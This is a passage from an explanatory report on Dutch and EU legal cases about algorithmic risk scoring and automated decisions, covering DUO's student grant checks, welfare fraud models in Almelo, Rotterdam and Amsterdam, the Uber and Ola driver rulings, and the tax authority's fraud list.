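
Under the strict approach, better reasons would seldom have changed the outcome. Toeslagen could have written, "You have not proved €190 of your costs, so you must repay the whole benefit," and the court would have upheld the decision. That clear explanation might have helped a parent who still had the missing receipt, but not one who had never paid the €190.

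Since October 2019, the same information has been much more useful. Suppose the parent in the decree's example learns exactly which €500 is missing and finds proof that she paid €300 of it. Her debt falls from €450 to €180. Before the change, that proof would not have reduced her debt, because €200 would still have been missing.

Foreign scandals that Bouwmeester mentions differ in the same way. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government raised debts with a faulty calculation, which people could dispute if they could see it. In Norway, people needed someone to question the rules themselves, because the national rules conflicted with European law. Under those rules, the welfare agency wrongly demanded at least 2,400 repayments, and about 80 people were wrongly convicted of fraud.

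Even before 2019, reasons could have helped Dutch parents who had been given the "intent or gross negligence" label. The Council of State had required strong grounds for that label since 2015. According to figures the Venice Commission took from *Ongekend onrecht*, Toeslagen had given it to between 25,000 and 35,000 people, and it was unjustified in 94% of cases. Officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had never told the parents the grounds. A parent who learned that Toeslagen had no grounds could have argued for a payment plan, even while the court upheld the debt.

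## Student grants and city welfare checks: proving bias in who gets investigated

How a file reached an official made no difference to what the childcare parents owed. It did eventually matter for students whom DUO, the student finance agency, accused of wrongly claiming the grant for living away from home. In November 2024 the education minister decided to cancel the fines and repayment demands of about 10,000 of them because DUO had discriminated when it chose whom to visit. The students could hardly have proved the discrimination from their own files.

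### How DUO chose its home visits

Students who live away from their parents can receive a higher grant. To catch those who were still living at home, DUO gave every recipient a risk score from 2012 until June 2023. The formula appears in Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study that DUO commissioned from a foundation that tests algorithms for bias:

Risk score = education weight × (points for age and distance + points for mismatched age data)

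The distance ran from the student's registered address to a parent's. The last term depended on differences between DUO's record of a student's age and the population register, and on how long the student had lived away from home. Suppose age and distance give 60 points and the last term is zero:

| Education | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocational, levels 1 and 2 | 1.2 | 72 |
| Vocational, levels 3 and 4 | 1.1 | 66 |
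| University of applied sciences | 1.0 | 60 |
| Research university | 0.8 | 48 |

A student in basic vocational training scored 50% higher than a research university student of the same age who lived equally far from her parents. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO grouped them into six risk categories. The formula was a fixed set of rules with no machine learning.

A DUO employee then went through the list for each region, in principle from the highest score down, and picked students for a home visit. The number depended on how many visits the outside inspection firms could make. Work instructions told staff to look for students registered near their parents, with a family that had young children, or with unrelated elderly people. Staff skipped couples, single parents and residents of student houses. DUO had exempted student houses after checking 366 students in Groningen in 2013, because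 it found little misuse there and such visits were difficult. The employees could also see each student's name, sex and date of birth. They followed no single protocol, so Algorithm Audit found it hard to establish how they chose.

A student who rented a room in a student house was therefore safe from a visit. A student who moved in with an aunt near her parents could be visited, because the short distance first raised her risk score and then gave the employee a separate reason to pick her. In 2014, students registered in the same postcode as their parents, but at a different address, had risk scores 3.7 times the average and a chance of a visit 8.3 times the average.

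Officials developed the criteria in a pilot and workshops in 2009 and 2010, relying on experience, common sense and patterns they noticed in lists of students. DUO based the weights on data about 934 students but did not document how it had selected them. As with the childcare risk model, any bias in earlier checks could have passed into the scores.

### Whether the criteria worked

DUO's targeted checks found wrongful claims about ten times as often as random checks did. In random samples, 3.6% of students in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017 were claiming the grant wrongly, compared with 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019 among the students DUO selected. This is a strong argument for targeted checks, and Algorithm Audit called the method effective. But the comparison measures the combined effect of the formula and the employees' choices, so it does not show that each criterion was justified.

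To test the criteria separately, Algorithm Audit went back to the random samples, which contained 387 and 293 students. It found no convincing differences between age groups, and differences between types of education only in 2014. Some distances did matter, including less than a kilometre. The samples were small, since at those rates they contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse. The 2017 sample also covered only vocational students, because a 2015 reform had ended the grant for new students in higher education, and this ruled out a comparison with university students. DUO therefore had no good evidence for two of its three criteria, though a larger sample might have supported them.

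### From lawyers' clients to national statistics

The criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court judgments. Algorithm Audit found no sign that members of parliament, auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO that the criteria could be biased. DUO did its own review of the profile after the childcare benefits scandal, but looked only for direct discrimination and found none.

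*Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering*, from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2025), defines direct discrimination as treating someone differently from a person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Discrimination is indirect when a criterion looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. DUO's formula contained neither nationality nor origin, so a check for direct discrimination would have found nothing wrong.

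The first evidence of indirect discrimination came from lawyers. In June 2023 three Dutch news organisations, Investico, NOS op 3 and the Hoger Onderwijs Persbureau, reported that 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers had assisted in these disputes (97.6%) had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those DUO checked, so the figure could not prove bias in the selection. The imbalance was still large enough that the minister stopped the selection immediately.

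The ministry then asked the consultancy PwC to investigate. According to a letter of 1 March 2024 from the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), PwC found it plausible that DUO had checked applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin more often than the risk profile would predict. The minister concluded from this that DUO had discriminated indirectly, and apologised.

PwC had to use neighbourhood data because DUO did not record students' origin. The missing data made DUO's bias harder to find, though the tax authority had broken the law partly by keeping data on second nationalities. To fill the gap, Statistics Netherlands (CBS) linked DUO's lists to its own records and released only group totals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals, which covered more than 300,000 grant recipients from several years.

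In 2014, the formula labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. DUO's employees then picked them for a visit 6.2 times as often. Even among students labelled high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked. The employees' selection might have corrected the software's bias, but it made the bias about three times as large. The study found no indication that individual employees were prejudiced. Their instructions alone may have caused the increase, for instance by exempting student houses.

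Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse. This is less than the 6.2 for selection, so if all these ratios compare whole groups, visits to these students ended in a finding of misuse more often than visits to others. That does not prove that DUO's employees had chosen well, because the findings depended on the inspectors' judgment, which may also have been biased. The researchers could not examine this. Nor could they tell whether these students misused the grant more often, because the random samples were too small.

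Objections could not correct the bias in whom DUO selected for investigation. Students with a non-European background made up between 79% and 85% of those who objected, and DUO upheld objections equally often regardless of the student's origin. Giving each of these students a fair hearing did not change the selection, because students whom DUO had never visited had nothing to object to.

### When biased selection spoils the evidence

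The legal rule that helped the students came from a city welfare case. Officials in Almelo were looking for welfare recipients with undeclared property abroad. They started with people who had a foreign nationality, had been born or had lived abroad, or whose parents had, and narrowed the group by holiday habits and fraud tips. This produced a list of 238 people with ties to Turkey. The officials investigated 20 of them, all Turkish nationals. One couple owned a building plot in Turkey, which a local estate agent valued at about €23,000. They admitted owning the plot when interviewed, and the city ended their welfare.

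The Centrale Raad van Beroep (2017), or Central Appeals Tribunal, nevertheless ruled in the couple's favour. The judges had asked Almelo which criteria it had used at each step and how many people of each nationality remained, and the city could not answer clearly. Since 2015 the Tribunal had allowed risk profiles with objective criteria, even ones that combined non-Dutch origin with age and holiday habits. By 2018 it had issued dozens of rulings on such checks, some for the municipalities and some against, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer. But Almelo could not show that it had used objective criteria, and it had investigated only people of Turkish origin or nationality. The Tribunal called this a "suspect" distinction, which only very weighty reasons can justify, and the city had to prove those reasons.

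Almelo said it had a reliable partner in Turkey and that many of its welfare recipients were Turkish. The judges found this insufficient. They excluded what the investigators had found in Turkey. They also excluded the couple's admission, because the interview had followed directly from the unlawful search. Without this evidence, the decision no longer rested on sound reasons.

The couple showed that Almelo had investigated only one group, and the city lost because it could not explain that choice. The couple did not have to prove that the city had intended to discriminate. In the SyRI case, the State's secrecy also counted against it, but the judges there set aside a law, while the court in the Almelo case cancelled an individual decision.

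The Tribunal ordered Almelo to decide again. The ruling did not let the couple keep undeclared property, since the city could still investigate them lawfully. The couple had submitted a valuation of the plot during a later application, which gave the city a starting point.

On 29 October 2024 the district court of Overijssel excluded evidence from a DUO home visit because the selection had been indirectly discriminatory, and it annulled DUO's decision because there was no other evidence. About two weeks later, the minister told parliament in Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* that other judges would probably do the same. The Overijssel court had rejected the Almelo couple's appeal in 2015. Land ownership can still be checked in the land register, but DUO could not replace its evidence because there is no way to check afterwards where a student was living in 2016.

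### Repaying 10,000 students

About 80 cases were then before the courts, and 23 students had asked DUO to reopen a closed case. The minister accepted that the 2024 studies were new facts that justified reopening closed cases, since no student could have raised them earlier. The minister decided to cancel all the fines and repayments without waiting for requests, which was also cheaper than handling each request separately, and set aside €61 million, including €14 million for carrying it out.

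Some of this money will go to students who really were living with their parents. The minister called that undesirable but saw no lawful way around it, because DUO had obtained the evidence unlawfully in every case. A smaller sanction than excluding the evidence might be enough when the finding is correct, but it would have been hard to apply here because DUO could not separate the honest students from the others without relying on the same visits.

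The apology of March 2024 had been narrower. In the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Fraudebestrijding door DUO* (2024), the Socialist member Beckerman asked why it did not cover students whom DUO had wrongly accused of fraud. The minister, Dijkgraaf, replied that the warnings and the investigation had concerned the fairness of the process. Computable reported that in November 2024 the AP also concluded that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and therefore unlawful. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that the AP found no objective justification for the criteria and that DUO had never evaluated how the algorithm worked.

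In April 2026 the ministry accepted that the State was also liable for damage (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2026). DUO will offer €2,000 plus interest to each of the roughly 10,000 students who had to pay a fine or repay a grant. They may instead try to prove their actual losses, but then they give up the fixed offer and may end up with less. About 12,000 others were visited without financial consequences. They had no decision to challenge, but DUO will offer them €500 each for the visit itself. Up to 4,000 people from the pilots before 2012 must come forward themselves, because DUO does not know exactly who they are.

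The ministry expects to spend €80 million on this compensation, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030. DUO is handling the claims itself, although some students doubted that it would be objective. The ministry is paying for independent legal support.

### Who has to prove what

Students and parents can also complain to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Under the Equal Treatment Act, someone who complains of discrimination must present facts that suggest it happened. The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. This eases the imbalance of information that the Council of State described in the AERIUS case.

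The Institute applied this rule to childcare benefits in 2022. It found from national statistics that the tax authority had scrutinized parents of foreign origin more often than other parents, and considered this enough to presume discrimination. When an individual parent complained, the tax authority had to prove that her origin had played no part in her treatment. The parent did not need to know her risk score or see the model.

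A student, Robin Pocornie, shifted the burden of proof without national statistics. During the pandemic, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU) supervised online exams with a program called Proctorio. Students had to pass several checks, including one by webcam, before they could see the questions, as PONT Data&Privacy's *Eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd* describes. Pocornie, who is Black, received the message "face not found" and suspected that the software had trouble with dark skin. In December 2022, the Institute ruled in an interim decision that she had presented enough facts to support that suspicion. It gave the university ten weeks to prove otherwise, according to Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate*.

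She lost this part of the complaint in October 2023, even though the burden of proof had shifted to the university and made it produce evidence. The university argued that students in general had problems logging in, as Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) reported. The Institute accepted that her difficulties could have had other causes, such as her glasses.

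The Institute also did not blame the university for failing to have the software tested for discrimination beforehand, Erasmus Magazine reported. Under the pressure of the pandemic, the university had relied on information from Proctorio. This standard was generous, because it leaves the testing to the first person the software harms, who has only one webcam and her own exam results to work with.

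Pocornie did win on how the university had handled her complaint. The Institute ruled that the university's seven-month delay was itself racial discrimination, and the university apologised for it. Ad Valvas reported both this finding and the one on the software in *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*. The Institute's decisions are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages (Erasmus Magazine, *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, 2022).

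Complaints about the government face another obstacle, because the Equal Treatment Act excludes acts in which the government exercises its authority over people, as *Motie van de leden Bamenga en Soepboer* noted in March 2024. But the act prohibits racial discrimination in social protection, which is why the Institute could hear the childcare complaints. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) counts student finance as social protection too, so students might be able to use the same route for a complaint about race. A student who objects only to the extra points for vocational education could not use it. The ministers conceded that this criterion was unjustified, but type of education is not among the characteristics the act protects, according to their answers published by Tweede Kamer.

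### Rotterdam: a model trained on past investigations

DUO has selected students for checks at random since June 2023 and wants to develop a new risk model. *Stand van de Uitvoering OCW 2026* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026) reports that DUO lacks enough reliable data on past checks to validate one. Random checks could supply such data, but slowly. If 3.6% of students are claiming wrongly, DUO would have to check about 2,800 students to find 100 cases. Rotterdam had avoided this delay by training a model on 12,707 earlier investigations of welfare recipients.

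The city used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare and invite those with high scores for a re-examination. According to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, the model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship, and officials' impressions, such as how well someone could influence others. It combined the results of 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The effect of one input therefore depended on many others, so someone on welfare could not have worked out alone why they scored high, even with their whole record.

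In 2021 the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office, warned that the model could produce biased outcomes. Language skills, for example, can stand in for a migration background even if the model does not use nationality. The auditors also criticised the city for not examining whether its algorithms worked better than the methods they had replaced. Rotterdam stopped using the model that year.

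The auditors had identified a risk, and the journalists could measure it because the city gave them the model. They changed one characteristic of an imaginary welfare recipient at a time and recalculated the score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise the score. This is good evidence of how the model treated those characteristics, but it does not show how many people the city investigated because of them, since officials did not call in everyone on the list.

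The Almelo ruling might have helped someone whom Rotterdam selected for investigation and then penalised. But she would first have needed facts that made the selection look suspect, and those became public only after the city had stopped using the model.

### Amsterdam: an interpretable model that the city tested for bias

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out new welfare applications that needed closer investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city built and tested it.

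Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including a person's assets, earlier benefit applications and the number of addresses on record. It left out nationality, sex and age. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate contribution for each characteristic and adds them up. An official can see how much each one raised or lowered a score, whereas Rotterdam's model offered no comparable breakdown. If the register wrongly listed four addresses for an applicant, she could recognise the mistake and have it corrected, provided that someone showed her Smart Check's breakdown.

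The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 earlier investigations. Their first tests showed that it wrongly flagged applicants of non-Dutch nationality more often than others, even though it did not use nationality. They then gave some training cases more weight and others less until the difference had largely disappeared.

The Participation Council, which advises the city and includes welfare clients, still opposed the project. Its members objected to treating people who ask for help as possible fraudsters, and did not believe a technical correction would settle that. No bias test could answer their objection, because they questioned whether the city should score applicants at all.

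In 2023 Amsterdam tried Smart Check on roughly 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than the city's staff did, and it was no better at finding the ones that deserved investigation. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people and choose them more accurately, and it dropped Smart Check in November 2023.

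The city's testing found the new bias before the model went into regular use. Comparing outcomes between groups contributed more to this than the model's interpretable design, and the city could have made the same comparison with an opaque model. A Dutch woman whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could have learned that her assets and addresses had raised her score, but she would have needed the results for all the other applicants to discover that it made this mistake more often with women. DUO's formula was even simpler, with three published criteria that a student could apply with a calculator, yet nobody measured its bias for more than eleven years.

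## Uber and Ola: what a company must tell a driver whom software cuts off

The General Administrative Law Act binds authorities but not companies, so a driver whose account Uber closes receives no *besluit*, cannot file an objection and gets no case file. Drivers therefore turned to the GDPR, which also binds companies. Uber and its competitor Ola managed their drivers' data from the Netherlands, so a group of British drivers and one from Portugal sued them in Amsterdam. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported the drivers.

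### How the apps matched, rated and flagged drivers

Uber's matching system grouped the nearest drivers and passengers into batches and looked for the best match within each batch, according to the compliance firm ComplyCloud. So whether a driver got a particular ride depended partly on who else was nearby. Uber also calculated an average rating for each driver. A newer system called upfront pricing set the fares for one of the drivers who sued.

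Ola assigned its drivers fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, and used both in automated decisions about work and pay. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* describes this, although its title is wrong, because the rulings were about personal data. Ola also fined drivers for rides its system classified as invalid.

Uber looked for fraud with a program called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules. Uber said that two employees of its risk team then investigated and that it closed an account only if both agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary on a labour-law website. Four drivers who had lost their accounts went to court. Uber had told each that they had committed fraud and that its decision was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's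 *Uber judgment*.

These four drivers wanted to know why Uber had cut them off. Other drivers wanted to prove they were employees, and needed to show how closely the software controlled their work. They asked both companies for their personal data and for an explanation of the systems that assigned rides and set their pay.

### The rulings of March 2021

The district court ruled in all three cases on 11 March 2021. According to *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the main dispute was whether the systems made decisions of the kind that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. If they did, the drivers could demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

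The court found that the drivers had not adequately explained why Uber's matching system affected them significantly. It reached a similar conclusion about Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities and allocation of rides. But Uber had to disclose the ratings for individual trips without identifying passengers, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*.

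The drivers won the right to an explanation only for Ola's automatic penalties, which affected their contractual rights. Ola had to tell them the main assessment criteria and the role those criteria played in the decision, so that the drivers could check whether it was correct and lawful. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no court in Europe had recognised such a right before.

The four drivers who had lost their Uber accounts got no explanation, because the court found that people had made the decisions. The drivers had not contested Uber's description of its risk team, and in Dutch civil cases a judge accepts claims that the other side does not contest. Gellert and colleagues called this part of the case clear-cut.

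About two weeks earlier, the same court had ruled the opposite way in a case about other drivers. It ordered Uber to reinstate drivers dismissed for alleged fraud, such as irregular trips or using software to manipulate the app, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden law professor's site, date that ruling to 24 February 2021 and present it as a case where the decisions did count as automated. Uber had not appeared in court, so the judge ruled by default. Neither ruling tested how Uber's staff had handled the files.

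### What changed on appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of the drivers' requests:

| System | District court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's matching | The drivers had not shown a significant effect | Uber must explain it |
| Uber's deactivations for fraud | Employees made the decisions | Decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated |
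| Ola's fraud scores, earnings profiles and ride allocation | The drivers had not shown a significant effect | Ola must explain them |

This time the deactivated drivers argued that no person had meaningfully intervened. Uber answered that its protocols required the risk team to examine facts beyond the software's signal. The Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown how its employees had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers. Nobody had contacted these drivers or asked for their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team in Kraków had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

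Uber had interviewed the remaining driver before closing the account, and the court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. Uber therefore had not breached Article 22 in this driver's case and did not have to explain its software.

The court was right to expect evidence from Uber, because only Uber knew what its employees had done with each file. But an interview is an unreliable sign of a real review. An employee can interview a driver and then confirm whatever the software flagged, or can skip the interview and still clear the driver after studying the routes and noticing a closed road. The court would have learned more from figures on how often the risk team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged.

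### Factors, weights and trade secrets

The companies now had to disclose which factors their systems had considered and the weight of each "at an aggregate level", which presumably means how heavily a factor counts in general, not its exact value in the code. They also had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) interprets this as a duty to explain individual decisions. Some scholars had argued that the GDPR requires only a general description of a system, which a company could write before making any decisions.

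Uber objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, help fraudsters avoid detection and benefit its competitors. The Dutch State had used a similar argument about fraudsters to keep the SyRI model secret. The Court of Appeal accepted that a company may have secrets to protect, but ruled that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate. Uber and Ola could protect their secrets by giving a partial explanation.

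The drivers lost on one important legal point. The court held that the right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It relied on the English and French texts of the GDPR, but acknowledged that the Dutch text could also cover partly automated decisions. Metikoš thinks the English and French texts allow the wider reading too, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority adopted that reading in 2020.

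Metikoš has the better argument about what drivers need, whichever reading of the text is correct. If a person makes the final decision but relies heavily on software, the driver still needs to know what the software found. Under the court's reading, a company that adds a competent reviewer no longer has to explain its software. That gives companies a good reason to add reviewers, but a driver who doesn't know what the software found has little to say to them.

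### Uber's failure to comply

In the case about matching and pricing, the court gave Uber one month to provide the data or pay a penalty, according to WageIndicator. The court also ruled that a PDF does not meet the GDPR's requirement that people can get their data in a machine-readable form to take elsewhere.

Two of the deactivated drivers, one British and one Portuguese, returned to court because Uber had not explained its decisions about them. On 5 October 2023 the district court ruled that Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, equal to 146 days of default at €4,000 a day, and that the daily penalty would continue. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had supplied more information only about the human review. It told the drivers nothing meaningful about the factors or logic behind the software's part in the decision, and again argued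 that the decision had not been automated. The judge refused to cap the penalty and thought that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

The ADCU had supported the drivers, so its account is partisan, but *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a record of the case by the EU agency Eurofound, also reports that the court found Uber had failed to comply. Six months after winning a right to an explanation, the drivers still did not know why the software had cut them off.

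### What the European court required in 2025

The Court of Appeal had said which information a company owes, but not how to present it. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave more guidance in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the firm gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The firm supplied nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm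 had done its duty.

The woman went back to court, where an expert recommended that she receive the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The firm would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check the answer.

The European court instead held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she could understand which data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would meet this requirement. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

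The words "actually applied" also mean the explanation must be true. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable score, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

The court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country may not deny access as a general rule when trade secrets are involved, as Austrian law did. National courts elsewhere in the EU must follow the judgment in similar cases, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). If a decision falls under Article 22, a company in Uber's position therefore cannot withhold its software from the judges, as the State did in the SyRI case.

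This protects secrets better than publishing them would, but the person must rely on a judge who may not understand the software either; the Viennese judge had needed an expert. The ruling also addressed only solely automated decisions, so it did not settle Metikoš's objection about people who rely on software.

### An explanation that fails and one that passes

Suppose an invented taxi app automatically blocks any driver who collects 55 or more fraud points in four weeks. One driver has 64:

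| What the software counts | Points each | Her number | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips at least 30% longer than the suggested route | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Rides she accepted but did not complete | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Phone previously linked to a blocked account | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | | | 64 |

The company could send her the formula *S* = 4*a* + 2*b* + 20*c* and add that it blocks drivers when *S* is at least 55. This explanation would be accurate and complete, but it would fail the European court's test because she could not tell what the letters stand for or which of her data the company used. With dozens of rules, the formula would be longer and even less useful. She would learn even less from a message that merely accuses her of fraud, like those that three of the Uber drivers received.

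An explanation that should be sufficient would list the nine long trips, the four uncompleted rides and the link between the driver's phone and a blocked account. It would say that the long trips counted most and the phone second. It would also say that the company would not have blocked her if she had made three fewer long trips or used a different phone, but that removing the uncompleted rides alone would not have changed the decision.

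She now knows what to dispute. Her total falls to 52 if three of the long trips were detours around a closed tunnel, and to 44 if she bought the phone second-hand from a former driver. She also knows that disputing only the uncompleted rides would not help, because she would still have 56 points.

This explanation protects part of the company's secret by leaving out the exact points. Drivers who compared enough of these letters could still work out roughly how many detours the software allows. If the company feared that, it could ask a court or regulator for permission to leave out the number of trips, but it would still have to mention the trips.

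However clear, the letter would fail if the software had also counted the driver's customer ratings and the company did not mention them. She would probably never find out. The woman in Austria noticed something was wrong because her good score contradicted the refusal, but a blocked driver would rarely have such a clue.

Even with a perfect letter, the block would be lawful only if an exception in Article 22 allowed software to decide alone. The company would also have to let the driver put her case to someone who could reverse the decision.

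### The fine of €824,990,000

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers in France. The Dutch authority, the AP, led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000.

The case was based on complaints from 171 drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The AP found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and had permanently deactivated them if the reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their income through Uber while blocked. The AP concluded that Uber had violated Article 22's ban on solely automated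 decisions and Article 13's requirement to tell drivers enough about automated decision-making. Uber has since stopped the violations.

The Court of Appeal had to judge whether Uber's employees had intervened enough. The AP found no human intervention at all in the decisions it examined, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). These included temporary blocks, which the AP treated as decisions in themselves because a blocked driver cannot earn money through the app.

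That is stricter than its approach to the childcare benefits risk model in 2020. It treated the model as outside Article 22, even though payments stopped before an official opened the file. If an automatic block counts as a decision because the driver loses income, an automatic hold on a benefit arguably should too.

Uber disputes the most serious finding. According to *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber's position slightly differently, saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. That wording suggests that it once did, though it may be a loose paraphrase. According to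 the same article, Uber says that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and has appealed. No court has yet given a final ruling. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 and that the legal maximum is 4%. The AP has not published how many drivers the software blocked, so outsiders cannot yet weigh the fine against the harm.

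### A claim on behalf of all drivers

A fine does not compensate the drivers. In 2026 WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, brought a collective action in the Netherlands for drivers in seven European countries who have completed at least one Uber ride since December 2020. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its claim, alleges that Uber's software unlawfully decides which rides drivers are offered and what they earn from them. The foundation also argues that Uber had no legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data, and wants Uber to destroy the data it used.

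The claim relies on trip data that drivers obtained through access requests. Oxera, a consultancy hired by the foundation, combined these data and estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the set were earning less per hour than before, losing an average of €7,508 a year. Uber may be able to show that other causes explain the loss, and drivers who request their data may differ from those who do not. But no driver could have discovered such a pattern from their own trips or from an explanation of a single fare or block.

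## The tax authority: a hidden fraud list, a data vault and selection models under review

Unlike Uber's drivers, who knew that the company had blocked them, most people on the Dutch tax authority's list of fraud signals did not know that the list existed. The tax authority used this list, the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (fraud signalling facility, or FSV), from November 2013 until 27 February 2020, when it shut it down after reporting by the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. By then the FSV contained entries on about 270,000 people.

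### How a tip became a label

An entry could begin with a tip, an official's suspicion or a request for information from another public body, such as the police. None of these shows that someone committed fraud. The investigation report on the FSV by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP, 2021) examined one table in the database, of signals about fraudulent tax returns. Officials had ticked the box "fraud" for about 47% of these signals. The rest were in the same system without the tick, and a colleague who found a name there might not notice the difference.

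A tax authority has to record tips because it must check whether people pay what they owe. But the AP found that the FSV had no legal basis and no clearly defined purpose. The tax authority kept entries for longer than necessary, did too little to restrict access, and involved its own data protection officer too late. The list also contained wrong and outdated information, which the tax authority took no steps to correct or remove. According to the AP, the state secretaries for finance explained that permanently erasing an entry required a specially built program.

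Thousands of employees could consult the FSV, the tax authority's fraud list. An entry could lead staff to check someone's tax returns by hand for years or refuse them a payment plan. In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined the Minister of Finance €3.7 million, its highest fine until then. The largest part, €1 million, was for keeping the list without a legal basis.

### Why nobody could object

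In a hypothetical case, the police ask the tax authority about a shopkeeper in 2015 because they are investigating his landlord, and an official enters the request in the FSV. The police lose interest in the shopkeeper, but the entry stays. In 2018 he falls ill, owes €6,000 in tax and asks to pay €250 a month for two years. An official sees the entry and refuses his request.

The shopkeeper can dispute the refusal. He will probably send proof of his illness and his income, since those are the obvious reasons to doubt that he can pay. He will not mention his landlord, because unless the refusal refers to the FSV, he cannot know that the decision depends on an old police request.

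He could not have objected to the entry itself either, because it was not a decision under the Awb. The GDPR gave him the right to see his data and have mistakes corrected, but only if he asked, and he had no reason to ask about a system he had never heard of. The tax authority started writing to the people on the list only after shutting it down.

### Twenty-five million files outside the search

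Once newspapers had written about the FSV, people could ask whether they were on it. In 2021, two citizens asked the minister under the GDPR whether they appeared on the tax authority's blacklists. An authority's answer to an access request is itself a decision, so the two had something they could object to and appeal, which the people on the list had never had.

The minister replied that their names were not in the FSV, but he could not check at the time whether they were in similar systems. The citizens appealed, and on 30 September 2026 the Council of State ruled in their favour (summarised in Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek en ook datakluis doorzoeken* (2026)).

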